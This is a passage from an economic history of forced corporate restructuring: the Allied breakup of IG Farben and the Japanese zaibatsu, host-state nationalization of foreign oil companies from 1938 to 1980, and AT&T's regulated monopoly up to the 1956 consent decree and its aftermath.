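Some of the Allies' reasons were military. The U.S. Military Government's *General Order No. 2*, which seized IG Farben's property in the American zone of Germany, accused the company of using its worldwide cartels to weaken other nations' ability to defend themselves. American officials had in mind a 1942 case in which the Justice Department accused Standard Oil of New Jersey of holding back synthetic rubber in the United States because of its agreements with IG Farben. Standard denied the charge but accepted a consent decree.

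Other reasons were political. Müller, in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, describes American officials who believed that a democratic government in Germany could stay independent only if competing firms replaced the monopolies and cartels. They took American antitrust law as their model. The scholar Owen Lattimore said in September 1945 that Japan's zaibatsu families had "merged completely with the militarists".

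The theory was weaker than the Allies made it sound. Germany fought the First World War before IG Farben existed, and a government bent on war can order from many small firms as well as from one large one. In Japan, ultranationalists murdered the head of Mitsui's holding company in 1932 because they saw big business as an enemy. But the two governments could hardly have armed as fast without these companies, and the companies profited from the conquests.

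### Dividing IG Farben

On July 5, 1945, the American military governor seized all IG Farben property in his zone, dismissed its entire management and suspended the shareholders' right to choose a new one. The French and British did much the same in their zones by November. On November 30, the four occupying powers issued Control Council *Law No. 9*, which gave the council legal title to all the company's property in Germany. The council aimed to use some plants for reparations, destroy those that served only for war, disperse the ownership of the rest, end the cartels and control research.

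The four powers never carried out this plan together. In the Soviet zone, the authorities dismantled some plants and turned others into state enterprises. In the West, each power began to protect the plants in its own zone: Hoechst in the American, Bayer in the British and BASF in the French. The British, for example, backed Bayer against a proposal to gather the synthetic fiber plants into a separate company. The Americans had wanted many small firms, and by early 1949 they had placed 169 IG Farben properties under trustees. But their administration was slow to get organized. Until December 1946, at least eight kinds of office had a say over the company in the American zone, including the army units that occupied its buildings.

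American prosecutors meanwhile indicted 24 IG Farben directors and managers, 23 of whom stood trial at Nuremberg until July 1948. The judges convicted 13 of plunder or using slave labor and sentenced them to between 18 months and eight years. They acquitted all the defendants of planning or waging aggressive war, the accusation the Allies had used to justify seizing the company. All 13 were free by 1951. Fritz ter Meer, whom the court had sentenced to seven years, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956.

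In late 1948 the Americans and British asked a panel of German experts to recommend how to divide IG Farben. They presented this as a technical matter and refused to let German officials take part, including Ludwig Erhard, the economics director of their combined zone, whose advisers wanted to break up monopolies as much as the Americans did. The panel's chairman was Hermann Bücher, a former head of the electrical company AEG and a friend of IG Farben's founder, Carl Bosch. Another member was deputy director of the company's Leverkusen plant. Müller quotes a 1950 letter in which Bücher promised to do everything he could to keep what Bosch had built "from falling apart". German officials had helped to pick the panel and shared its aim, because they thought that West Germany could not pay for its imports without large exporters.

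An Allied law of August 1950 provided the legal basis for the breakup. By then the Allies had changed their aim and, according to the Tripartite I.G. Farben Control Group's *Bericht zur RM-Schlußbilanz und DM-Eröffnungsbilanz*, a report on the liquidation, wanted units large enough to remain independent and competitive in changing economic conditions. Hoechst, which had reassembled most of the small firms in the American zone, became a corporation on December 7, 1951. Bayer followed on December 19 and BASF on January 30, 1952. About a dozen smaller businesses also became independent.

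As in the Standard Oil breakup, shareholders exchanged their old shares for shares in the successor companies, and the Allies did not keep the property they had taken. Each successor generally received the patents on its own laboratories' inventions and free licenses to the others' patents. All three successors were already growing fast. Bayer's sales more than doubled between 1949 and 1951, to DM 891 million, and it had built a new raw film factory to replace one it had lost in the Soviet zone.

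After the breakup, IG Farben survived until 2012 as a shell company to settle debts. In 1957 it agreed to pay DM 30 million to former forced laborers at its Auschwitz plant.

### What the breakup did to invention

Poege used the breakup of IG Farben to test whether competition encourages or discourages invention. Companies usually merge or split for reasons connected with their technology, which makes the effect of competition hard to isolate. The boundaries between IG Farben's successors mostly followed the occupation zones, which the Allies had drawn without considering the chemical industry.

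Poege digitized German patents from the 1920s to the 1960s and sorted the chemical ones into 135 classes. IG Farben filed its patents under one name, but each patent listed its inventors. Poege used the inventors' locations to assign up to 90 percent of the company's patents to its successor firms.

Poege measured concentration in each patent class by adding up the squares of the applicants' percentage shares of patents. A single applicant with every patent would score 10,000. Poege calculated this index for 1925–1939 twice, first with IG Farben as one company and then as if its successors had already been separate companies. The difference, C, is how much the breakup would have reduced concentration in that class.

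| Technology class | IG Farben's share of patents | Index as one company | Index if split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo-based dyes | 76% | 5,910 | 1,582 |
| Synthetic plastics | 51% | 2,647 | 869 |
| Chemical fibers | 29% | 891 | 219 |
| Drug development | 15% | 253 | 107 |

Poege then compared patenting in the classes before and after the breakup. In simplified form, the equation is

log(P) = β × log(C) + s + y + e

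P is the number of patents in a class in one year, with more weight given to patents that resemble later patents more than earlier ones. As in Moser and Voena's equation, s and y adjust for differences between classes and years, and e is the error. β measures how strongly patenting depends on C. Poege estimated it separately for 1948–1951 and 1952–1961, each relative to the prewar years.

β rose by 0.107 between the two periods. For a class in which the breakup lowered the index by 200 points, this means 77 percent more patents than in a class it did not affect, or about 36 more a year.

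This figure probably overstates the gain, because some of the later rise was recovery. The patent office closed from 1945 to 1947, and for the next four years patenting in the most affected classes was still lower than usual relative to the others. Measured from the pre-war level, the same formula gives a gain of about 44 percent. But recovery cannot explain most of the effect. Firms with no link to IG Farben had no such slump in these classes, and their patenting still rose by about 60 percent after 1951. The result also holds when Poege allows for bomb damage, the dismantling of factories and the division of Germany.

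The number of patents jumped immediately in 1952 while their average quality fell, so at first firms were probably patenting more of what they already had. Quality-weighted patents rose gradually, as one would expect from new research. In a separate test of 355 firms, those working on the same technologies as IG Farben increased their patenting most. Selling the same products seemed to matter less, which suggests that other firms were learning from the successors' research. The successors also patented more, but there were too few for a statistical test.

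The breakup seems to have helped customers too. New suppliers entered and prices fell, according to an earlier version of the study that Ederer (2021) comments on in *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*.

### Taking the zaibatsu from their owners

In Japan the occupation, under General Douglas MacArthur, worked through the existing government. In the fall of 1945 the four largest zaibatsu agreed to dissolve their top holding companies under a plan proposed by Yasuda. MacArthur's headquarters accepted the plan but reserved the right to go further. It had the Japanese government set up a Holding Company Liquidation Commission, with Japanese members, to take over the shares and sell them.

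On October 8, 1946, commissioners went to the offices of Mitsui and Mitsubishi with two trucks and an escort of armed American military police. They took away 46 sealed boxes containing ¥1.25 billion in stocks and bonds. In March 1947 the government also named 56 members of ten zaibatsu families who had to hand over their personal securities, worth another ¥1.2 billion. By late 1947 the commission had collected the shares that 83 holding companies owned.

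The commission offered each company's shares first to its employees and then to people who lived near its factories. It sold the rest through brokers or at auction. By March 1950 employees had bought about 39 percent of the shares sold.

Ericson found that the commission persuaded the Americans to allow cash payments to the families from June 1947. The original plan, which historians have often reported as the outcome, was to give them only bonds they could not sell for ten years. Mitsui's owners received nearly ¥1.2 billion for holding company shares with a paid-up value of about ¥630 million. The Japanese finance ministry's one-time wealth tax, which parliament passed in November 1946, was much harsher and took 85 percent of the taxable assets of the ten largest family groups.

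Between 1945 and 1950 the designated family members' net assets fell by 17 percent in yen but by 97 percent after inflation. Ericson attributes their losses to the tax, land reform and inflation, not to the breakup of the zaibatsu, but the breakup also contributed. Shares in companies with factories and land can keep some of their value when prices soar, but cash cannot, so a forced sale of shares during the inflation was costly even at a fair price.

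The occupation also removed the people who ran the companies. A purge that began in January 1947 barred 1,335 executives from top posts in private firms. Its list of firms left out six of Mitsui's 22 main subsidiaries, so a law of January 1948 applied directly to the zaibatsu families' relatives and appointees. The law forced 2,798 company officers to resign, though some had already lost their posts in the purge.

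Two laws of 1947 dealt with the companies themselves. The Antimonopoly Act, Japan's first antitrust law, banned holding companies and cartels and created a Fair Trade Commission to enforce the bans. The Deconcentration Law of December 1947 let the liquidation commission split up any company large enough to restrict competition. In February 1948 the liquidation commission designated 325 companies under this law. It eventually split 11 of them and made a few others sell plants or shares.

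### Washington changes its mind

By 1948 American officials cared more about whether Germany and Japan could recover and resist communism than about who owned their industry. The United States was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to supply Japan with food and raw materials, and breaking up Japan's largest companies seemed likely to prolong the expense. William Draper, an investment banker turned general, pressed this argument in both countries. He had run economic policy in the American zone of Germany before becoming under secretary of the Army in 1947.

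Business critics made the program a political problem in the United States. In October 1947 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* accused the occupation of planning "the biggest burglary in history". In December James Lee Kauffman, a lawyer who had represented American companies in Tokyo, attacked deconcentration in *Newsweek*, and Senator William Knowland opposed it in Congress. The Army then sent a review board of five Americans, mostly businessmen, to check the commission's plans. By January 1949, when the *New York Times* reported on its work, the board had named only 50 companies.

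*Antitrust in Japan* (Hadley 1970) describes a Japanese government that appeared to comply with the program while resisting it, and also emphasizes the role of conservative American businessmen. The economist Eleanor Hadley had helped draft the American plans and worked on them in Tokyo. She also had reason for resentment, because MacArthur's intelligence chief had put her under suspicion as a security risk, and it took her seventeen years to clear her name and return to government work.

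James Martin, who had led the effort against cartels in the American zone of Germany, similarly blamed American business for the effort's failure. The lobbying clearly hurt the program in Japan, but it probably affected the timing more than the direction. The British and French also protected the German plants in their zones, without pressure from an American lobby. The slow pace of the work helped opponents too. The liquidation commission designated its 325 companies two and a half years after Japan surrendered, when Washington was already losing interest.

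### What came back

The banks were the most important omission from the breakup in Japan. The occupation dissolved the two largest trading companies, Mitsui Bussan and Mitsubishi Shoji, but left the financial institutions "untouched", as Hadley puts it. When the industrial companies needed money to rebuild, they borrowed from the banks that had belonged to the same zaibatsu.

Japan weakened the Antimonopoly Act in 1949 and again in 1953, after the occupation had ended, so that companies could own more of one another's shares. Firms from the old groups bought small stakes in each other, partly to prevent takeovers, and their presidents began to meet regularly. These looser groups, called keiretsu, usually had a bank at the center. Some companies the occupation had split also merged again, including Mitsubishi Shoji in 1954 and Mitsui Bussan in 1959.

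The families did not regain control. In July 1951 headquarters canceled the restrictions on the 56 family members, and several took jobs in business. Kishichirō Ōkura, the head of a smaller zaibatsu, recovered one of his former companies, a hotel and golf resort, when its employees sold him their shares. He later hired Iwajirō Noda, the commissioner who had overseen the sale of the Ōkura family's stocks, to run his hotels. In the 1990s a great-grandson of Mitsubishi's founder headed Mitsubishi Bank, but the family no longer owned the group. Nobody in a keiretsu could give orders to the whole group the way a zaibatsu's top holding company had.

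In Germany, Alfried Krupp did get his steel and arms company back. An American court had convicted him of plunder and using slave labor, sentenced him to twelve years in prison and confiscated his fortune. In May 1950 the Allied High Commission said it would not let people who had furthered Nazi aggression regain ownership of the coal and steel industries. Eight months later the American High Commissioner freed Krupp and returned his property, and in 1953 he resumed control of the company.

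The occupiers had also split Germany's three largest commercial banks into regional ones, but by 1958 all three had reunited. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst stayed apart, since each had its own research, factories and sales organization, and a name that went back to the nineteenth century.

### What the army made possible

An occupying army could take control of a company in a day, whereas the American government had needed years of litigation against Standard Oil. The US military governor removed IG Farben's whole management without a trial, and the owners could not challenge the seizure in court or turn to a legislature for protection. No elected government in Germany or Japan could easily have done this, because the same companies funded politicians and employed many voters. Defeat had also discredited the owners. The Japanese parliament did tax their wealth very heavily, but it acted under an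 occupation that wanted the same result.

But the army did not have enough staff to run what it seized, so it depended on German trustees and Japanese commissioners, many of whom sympathized with the owners. Noda refused to search for assets that the zaibatsu families had not declared, and he would not show lists of their assets even to the tax office. The occupiers could have overruled the trustees and commissioners, but they would have needed to know the companies well enough to see what these men were keeping from them.

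The changes that lasted had local defenders. In Japan, the younger salaried managers who rose through the purge did not want to give their new power back to the families. In West Germany, Erhard fought industry for years to get a West German competition law. The law parliament passed in 1957 banned most cartels, with many exceptions, but the government had no power to block mergers until 1973.

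## Host states nationalize the oil companies, 1938–1980

Governments that took over foreign oil companies were in a much weaker position than the Allies had been when they broke up the largest companies in occupied Germany and Japan. This was because the oil companies came mainly from Britain and the United States, whose navies could close a port. Mexico nevertheless kept the oil industry it took in 1938. Iran nationalized its oil in 1951 and lost control of it three years later. By 1980 most of the large exporters in the developing world owned their oil.

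### The concession system

A typical concession gave one company the sole right to find and produce oil across a huge area for decades. In 1901 the shah of Persia sold the London investor William Knox D'Arcy a sixty-year concession covering most of the country for £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 percent of the annual profits. D'Arcy's rights passed to the company now called BP, in which the British government bought a majority stake in 1914. Under many later concessions, the company paid the host government a royalty, a fixed amount for each ton or barrel.

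After the Second World War, seven Western companies dominated the international oil trade. Three of them, later known as Exxon, Mobil and Chevron, had been parts of Standard Oil until 1911. The seven owned tankers, refineries and filling stations as well as wells, so they sold much of their crude oil to themselves. They also set and published the "posted price", which came to determine how much tax they owed the host government.

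Venezuela won an equal split of oil profits in the 1940s, and Saudi Arabia did the same in 1950. The companies gave way fairly easily because they could deduct these payments from their taxes at home. But the companies still decided how much to pump and what to charge. In August 1960 Exxon, then called Standard Oil of New Jersey, cut its posted prices in the Persian Gulf by as much as 14 cents a barrel without consulting the producing countries. Five of them founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) a month later.

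### Mexico survives a boycott

Mexico's takeover grew out of a wage dispute. In December 1937 a federal labor board awarded oil workers a raise worth $7.3 million a year, and the Supreme Court upheld it the following March. The companies refused to comply. They reported earning only $3.7 million in 1936, but the government accused them of hiding profits and put the figure at $15.4 million. *The Empire Struck Back* (Maurer 2011) argues that the American companies were willing to gamble because their Mexican fields were old and declining, and because they wanted to warn unions and governments elsewhere. Workers began to seize loading terminals. President Lázaro Cárdenas nationalized the industry on March 18, 1938, and later created a state company, Pemex, to run it.

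The companies organized a boycott, which Britain joined. Mexican oil exports fell by half and Nazi Germany became the main customer, according to the Office of the Historian's *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*. Pemex was also short of refining chemicals and equipment, according to EBSCO's *Mexico Nationalizes Foreign Oil Properties*, and traded oil for machinery.

But courts in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands refused to help the old owners recover oil that Mexico had sold. A French appeals court even made Mexican Eagle, the Shell subsidiary that produced most of Mexico's oil, pay damages to distributors whose cargoes the company had held up for ten months. Mexicans were also using much more oil, so Pemex could make up for lost exports by selling at home.

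Washington accepted Mexico's right to take the companies but insisted that it pay for them. Secretary of State Cordell Hull persuaded the Treasury to suspend its purchases of Mexican silver, which had supplied 24 percent of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes. The Office of the Historian says the Treasury's opposition later forced Hull to back down, whereas Maurer treats the silver policy as a sanction that worked. The Treasury cut its price for silver only from 45 to 43 cents an ounce, so fear of harsher measures probably had more effect than the cut itself.

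The United States wanted a friendly neighbor during the Second World War, so it pressed Mexico and the oil companies to settle. In 1942 Mexico agreed to pay American companies about $29 million. Time's *Oil Soap for Harry* called Standard Oil of New Jersey the "chief loser", although it was to receive 75 percent of the money, or nearly $22 million. Maurer calculates that the company had paid only $19.2 million, in 1938 dollars, for everything it owned in Mexico.

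Mexican Eagle did better still. It held out until 1947 and settled for $81.5 million plus interest. Maurer values the payments at $43.6 million in 1938 dollars, more than three times the company's stock market value in 1936. This comparison somewhat overstates Mexico's generosity, because Mexican Eagle settled its rights to the best new field, Poza Rica, only in 1937, and investors in 1936 may already have marked down the shares for fear of a government takeover. But Maurer makes a good case that the companies got at least a fair price.

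### Iran takes the oil but cannot sell it

In Iran the British company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, paid more in taxes to London than in royalties to Tehran. When Saudi Arabia got half the profits from its American producers in December 1950, Anglo-Iranian's terms became impossible to defend. Iran's parliament voted to nationalize the company in March 1951, and Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister the following month.

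Iran gained the wells, the pipelines and the world's largest refinery, at Abadan. The British staff refused to work for the new state company and had left by October. Iranian engineers kept part of the refinery running for local needs, but exporting the oil was much harder. Anglo-Iranian withdrew its tankers and threatened to sue anyone who bought from Iran. The other large companies, which controlled most of the remaining tankers, supported Anglo-Iranian and feared that their own host states would copy Iran. They replaced the missing oil by pumping more in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq. In 1952 the Royal Air Force pressured the tanker *Rose Mary* into putting in at Aden, a British colony, where a court awarded its Iranian cargo to Anglo-Iranian.

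Courts in Italy and Japan ruled for buyers of Iranian oil in 1953, and the International Court of Justice had already decided that it had no jurisdiction over Britain's complaint. Iran therefore had a respectable legal claim to its oil, but it lacked enough ships and customers, and its exports fell almost to nothing.

Some British officials wanted to send troops. *I'll pay you later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) quotes one who wrote in September 1951, "We have a duty to stay and use force to protect our interest". The cabinet decided against an invasion because President Truman would not support one. In August 1953, however, the British and American intelligence services backed a coup that removed Mossadegh and restored the shah's power.

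Under a 1954 settlement, Iran kept formal ownership of its oil industry, but a group of foreign companies ran it, sold the oil and gave Iran half the profits. BP, formerly Anglo-Iranian, held 40 percent of the group, and five American companies, which had held no stake in Iran before, together held another 40 percent. Shell took 14 percent and a French company 6 percent.

### The obsolescing bargain

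In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon offered an explanation of why host governments keep reopening such deals. He called it the obsolescing bargain. A company is in the stronger position at first because it can take its money and skills to another country. Once it has built wells and pipelines, it cannot take them away, and Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) describe them as hostages.

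Suppose a field costs $100 million to develop and then produces $40 million worth of oil a year for ten years, with running costs of $10 million a year. Ignoring interest, the company needs another $10 million a year to recover its investment, so it will agree to pay the government at most $20 million a year. Once it has spent the $100 million, though, it is better off staying as long as it covers its running costs. The government can then demand almost $30 million a year, and the company will pay, even though it will never recover most of its investment.

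If the company refuses, the government can threaten to seize the field, but how much it would gain depends on whether it can run the field and sell the oil.

| What the government does | What it earns in a year |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the original contract | $20 million |
| Seizes the field, but can sell only a quarter of the oil because of a boycott | Nothing, because sales of $10 million only cover the running costs |
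| Seizes the field and sells all the oil, but loses skilled staff, so running costs rise to $15 million | $25 million |

Iran's position was weaker than Vernon's logic would suggest. Anglo-Iranian had already built the Abadan refinery, but its tankers and customers were outside Iran and beyond the government's control. Sunk investment gives a government a reason to demand more, but the demand is believable only if the government can do without the company. Vernon's logic fits wells, which cannot move, better than it fits an AI company's software.

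### Libya begins with the weakest company

By 1970 oil exporters had many more customers to choose from. More than 300 private companies and 50 state-owned ones had entered the international oil business since 1953. Many of the newcomers depended on a single country for their crude, and Libya was the first to fully exploit that dependence.

Occidental Petroleum, an American company, got nearly all of its foreign crude from Libya, whereas Exxon could draw on fields all over the world. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, an army officer who had seized power in 1969, wanted a higher price for the country's oil. In 1970 his government ordered Occidental to cut production by more than a third. Occidental's chairman, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon to sell him replacement oil at close to cost so that he could hold out, but Exxon offered only the market price. In September Occidental accepted a 30-cent increase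 in the posted price of a barrel and a tax increase from 50 to 58 percent. The other companies in Libya soon accepted similar terms.

Qaddafi was also lucky that Europe could not easily replace Libyan oil. The Suez Canal had been closed since 1967, and a pipeline that brought Saudi oil to the Mediterranean was out of service. In January 1971 the companies agreed to share oil with any company that Libya forced to cut production, but this was too late to keep the price from rising. Exporters in the Persian Gulf won better terms the next month.

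Governments then moved from raising prices to taking ownership. Algeria took 51 percent of the French oil companies there in February 1971, and Libya nationalized BP's share of a large field in December. BP threatened to sue buyers, as it had in the 1950s, but this time Libya found customers in the Soviet bloc. Iraq nationalized its main foreign producer in 1972 and sold oil to the Soviet bloc and France. In 1973 Libya took 51 percent of most of the remaining large producers.

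The companies' home governments did not send troops. Paltseva and colleagues report that American, British and French military interventions fell from an average of 2.5 a year to one in the mid-1960s, and the Vietnam War made Americans even less willing to fight for an oil contract. When Arab exporters cut off oil to the United States in October 1973 over its support for Israel, the US government did not respond with force. The posted price of Saudi oil roughly quadrupled between the summer of 1973 and January 1974.

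### Saudi Arabia buys its producer

Four American companies owned Aramco, which produced nearly all of Saudi Arabia's oil. The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, argued that sudden nationalization would leave the government with oil but without the companies' sales networks, and proposed that it buy into Aramco instead. The government took 25 percent in 1973 and raised its stake to 60 percent in 1974. In 1980 it finished paying for the rest, with full ownership backdated to 1976.

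Aramco's staff stayed, and an American remained chief executive until 1988. The four American companies went on marketing most of the oil and earned a fee for their technical services. Meanwhile, Aramco trained Saudis to take over. Ali al-Naimi, a Saudi geologist who had joined the company as a boy, became its president in 1984. The Saudi government could be patient because it was already collecting most of the profit through taxes.

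Venezuela also paid compensation, about $1 billion, when it nationalized its oil industry on January 1, 1976. It turned the largest foreign companies' local branches into state companies with new names and kept their Venezuelan managers. But Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, found that the industry had been preparing for a takeover since the late 1950s, when the government stopped granting concessions. Companies explored less, and skilled foreign employees left years before the state took over.

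Çakır Melek also compared oil output per worker in Algeria, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela with that in the United States. The ratio was between 30 and 60 percent lower in the five years after nationalization than in the five years before. In Algeria, foreigners held 98 percent of the managers' and engineers' jobs in 1962 but only 28 percent in 1971.

Four countries are a small sample, and lost skill does not explain all of the fall. Some governments held back output to save oil or support the price. American output per worker also rose by about 30 percent between 1976 and 1985, which makes the later cases look worse by comparison. Still, the contrast with Aramco suggests that a gradual purchase works best if the staff have a reason to stay. Venezuela gained little from a long wait because companies expecting to lose their fields had no reason to look for new ones.

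### What the statistical studies found

In *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, Kobrin (1985) argued that governments learned from each other's attempts. Mexico's and Iran's troubles discouraged other countries by showing that the companies could shut a country out of the world market. The North African takeovers of 1971 then showed that they no longer could. Kobrin's test supported the idea of a wave between 1970 and 1984. But all the exporters faced the same tight oil market at once, so some might have nationalized even without seeing others do it.

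Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, summarized on VoxEU, covered 73 takeovers between 1960 and 2002. Nationalization was more likely when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when a country had few checks on its rulers. The result held within individual countries over time, so lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Libya do not fully explain it.

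Guriev and colleagues argue that a government may seize an efficient company instead of simply taxing its windfall because no outside authority can make the government keep its promises. It honors a contract only while it expects future cooperation to be worth more than what it could take today. If the oil price in the example above doubled and the company still paid only $20 million, seizing the field would bring in $65 million a year, even with the higher running costs.

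High oil prices only partly explain when states nationalized. Algeria, Libya and Iraq all acted before the great price rise of late 1973, and the takeovers helped OPEC to raise prices, so high prices were partly a result of nationalization as well as a cause.

Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, used a different measure of nationalization, the founding of a national oil company, in 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005. High prices, weak checks on the ruler and recent nationalizations elsewhere all made nationalization more likely. Iran nationalized in 1951 even though prices were low and Mossadegh faced an active parliament. Mahdavi attributes this to resentment that Britain had long received more of the profit from Iranian oil than Iran did, while Saudi Arabia and the United States split the profit from Saudi oil almost equally. The evidence for this explanation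 is weaker, because few countries have published figures on how profits were split.

### Who gained

The major oil companies lost control of most of their crude supply. Their production from reserves they controlled fell from 25.5 million barrels a day in 1973 to 6.7 million in 1982. They kept their refineries and filling stations, and became large buyers of oil they had once owned.

The oil companies also became more cautious with new investments. Paltseva and colleagues examined 2,620 oil and gas projects in 49 countries that began producing between 1974 and 1999. In countries with weak checks on the government, the companies delayed investment, production and tax payments by about two years compared with other countries, so that the government always had more to gain by waiting than by seizing the project. The delay did not exist before the change in power around 1970. It cost these governments,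 including those that had never nationalized anything, the equivalent of about $80 million in taxes per project.

Treasuries usually gained revenue overall despite such costs. Mahdavi writes for SAIS ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, that states collect more when their own company runs production. A state can tax its own company more heavily than a private one, which might leave, and can see what the oil costs to produce. Output may shrink over time, so the state would get a larger share of a smaller amount.

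Ordinary people gained less reliably. Maurer found that Mexican oil workers' real pay was about the same in 1944 as in 1937, even though their wage dispute had led to the takeover. Pemex never fully carried out the award that the foreign companies had refused to pay, and in 1940 it won the right to dismiss newer workers and cut the highest wages. The government's oil revenue rose, but for years most of the increase came from a tax that Mexican drivers paid on gasoline.

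Rulers gained the most from nationalization. Mahdavi's *Power Grab* (2020) combines data on national oil companies, government revenue, and how long leaders and regimes lasted. Both leaders and regimes were more likely to survive after nationalizing, because oil revenue paid for political support. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a ruler who already feels secure may be more willing to risk a fight with foreign companies. Qaddafi held power for 42 years, and the Saudi royal family still rules. The shah of Iran took over operations from the foreign companies in 1973, after learning that Arab exporters had got a better deal. The companies retaliated in 1976 by making it harder for Iran to sell its oil abroad, and a revolution overthrew the shah in 1979.

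## The Bell System from private monopoly to breakup, 1913–1984

While other governments were taking over foreign oil companies, the United States left its telephone network in private hands. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), the parent of the Bell System, owned nearly all of it. The system included local telephone companies, a long-distance network, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research laboratory Bell Labs. AT&T protected this monopoly for decades by accepting regulation.

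### Regulation in exchange for monopoly

After Alexander Graham Bell's basic patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies began offering local telephone service. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907, argued that telephones worked best as a single system under public regulation. In 1909 AT&T also bought about 30 percent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1913, while Congress was considering nationalizing the long-distance network, according to *100th Anniversary of the Kingsbury Commitment*.

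On December 19, 1913, AT&T settled in a short letter from a vice president, Nathan Kingsbury. The company promised to sell its Western Union shares, limit its purchases of independent companies and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), written the same day, the president called the offer "very gratifying".

The Kingsbury Commitment let AT&T keep the companies it had already bought and did not require it to connect its local customers with those of a rival exchange in the same town, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone still needed two telephones. Accounts differ on how far it limited new purchases. The FCC, the federal agency that has regulated telephones since 1934, says AT&T promised to stop them. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* says AT&T had to stop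 only if the federal regulator objected, and Mackinac Center's *When did telecommunications regulation take root?* says AT&T could buy a local system if it sold an equal share of lines. None of these versions would have reduced AT&T's existing share of the market.

The Post Office controlled the telephone system from August 1, 1918, to August 1, 1919. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had long wanted the government to own it, but he left AT&T's managers in charge. He introduced a charge for connecting new telephones and in January 1919 raised long-distance rates by about 20 percent, and public ownership became associated with higher bills. State regulators challenged his power to set rates and lost in the Supreme Court. When Congress returned the lines, it kept his rates in force for up to four more months, which gave the companies time to ask state regulators to make those rates permanent.

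In 1921 Congress exempted mergers between competing telephone companies from antitrust laws if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests. The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC, required interstate rates to be "just and reasonable", and made companies get permission before building new interstate lines. State commissions regulated local rates. These rules gave customers some protection from overcharging but also made it hard for anyone to compete with AT&T.

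### The 1949 suit and the 1956 decree

AT&T owned both the local Bell companies and Western Electric, which sold them most of their equipment. Regulators set telephone rates to cover the local companies' costs. If Western Electric charged $130 for a switch that a rival would sell for $100, the local company would recover the extra $30 from callers over time, and AT&T would keep it. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

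Judge Harold Greene's opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982) recounts how AT&T escaped an earlier antitrust case. In 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Labs asked the Defense Department to get the case suspended, but the attorney general refused. In June 1953 the next administration's attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel at a resort in West Virginia. According to the counsel's memorandum, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". In July the secretary of defense sent Brownell a letter warning that separating Western Electric from AT&T would harm vital national interests. AT&T had written the letter, and the Pentagon had made only two minor changes.

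A court approved the parties' consent decree on January 24, 1956, after a hearing whose transcript runs to six pages. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to limit its business to regulated communications and government work, and license its patents to anyone who applied. Existing patents were free to most applicants, while later ones carried a reasonable royalty.

Thomas Kauper, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1972 to 1976, considered the decree "profoundly anticompetitive" because it kept AT&T out of computers. In Kauper (2009), *The AT&T Case*, he wonders whether the government would have needed to sue IBM if AT&T had been free to compete with it. But AT&T could have used its telephone profits to dominate the young computer industry.

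### What the free patents did

The patents covered much more than telephones, including the transistor, which Bell Labs had invented in 1947. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) tested whether opening the patents to everyone led to more inventions. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited each Bell patent, since inventors cite earlier patents that their work builds on. They then matched the Bell patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. The estimated effect is how much more citations rose for the Bell patents than for the matched patents after the decree. Moser and Voena made the same kind of comparison for the confiscated German patents.

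In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree increased follow-on inventions by 17 percent, mainly from young and small companies. The published version found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. A new firm could use Bell's patents to build a radio or a computer and sell it to anyone, but a firm that built a better telephone switch still had to sell it mostly to Bell's local companies, which bought from Western Electric.

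Citations are an imperfect measure, because companies may cite a patent more openly once they no longer fear being sued over it. But that should have happened in telecommunications too, and citations there showed no gain. This suggests that Bell kept rivals out through its control of the customers, not its patents.

### Rivals find a way in

AT&T prohibited customers from attaching anything to its telephones that it had not supplied. The FCC upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling in November 1956, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that helped them and did not harm the public. In 1968 the FCC applied this principle to the Carterfone, a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio, and struck down the ban on outside equipment.

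AT&T then required customers to connect outside equipment through a protective device that it supplied. Some experts, including a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, agreed that the network needed protection. But Greene heard evidence that AT&T delivered the devices late, charged too much for them and required them for equipment identical to its own. When the FCC later replaced the devices with equipment certification, the network kept working, and AT&T could not prove at trial that the change had done any harm.

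Competition in long distance came from Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), which in 1963 asked to build a chain of radio towers between Chicago and St. Louis. The FCC approved the plan in 1969. But MCI could reach most customers only through Bell's local lines, and AT&T restricted its access to them. Under one AT&T rule, for instance, a customer in St. Louis could not use MCI to reach Chicago and then AT&T to reach Maryland unless the customer also had an office in Chicago. Such restrictions made it very hard for a competitor to build its network one route at a time.

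### The 1974 suit

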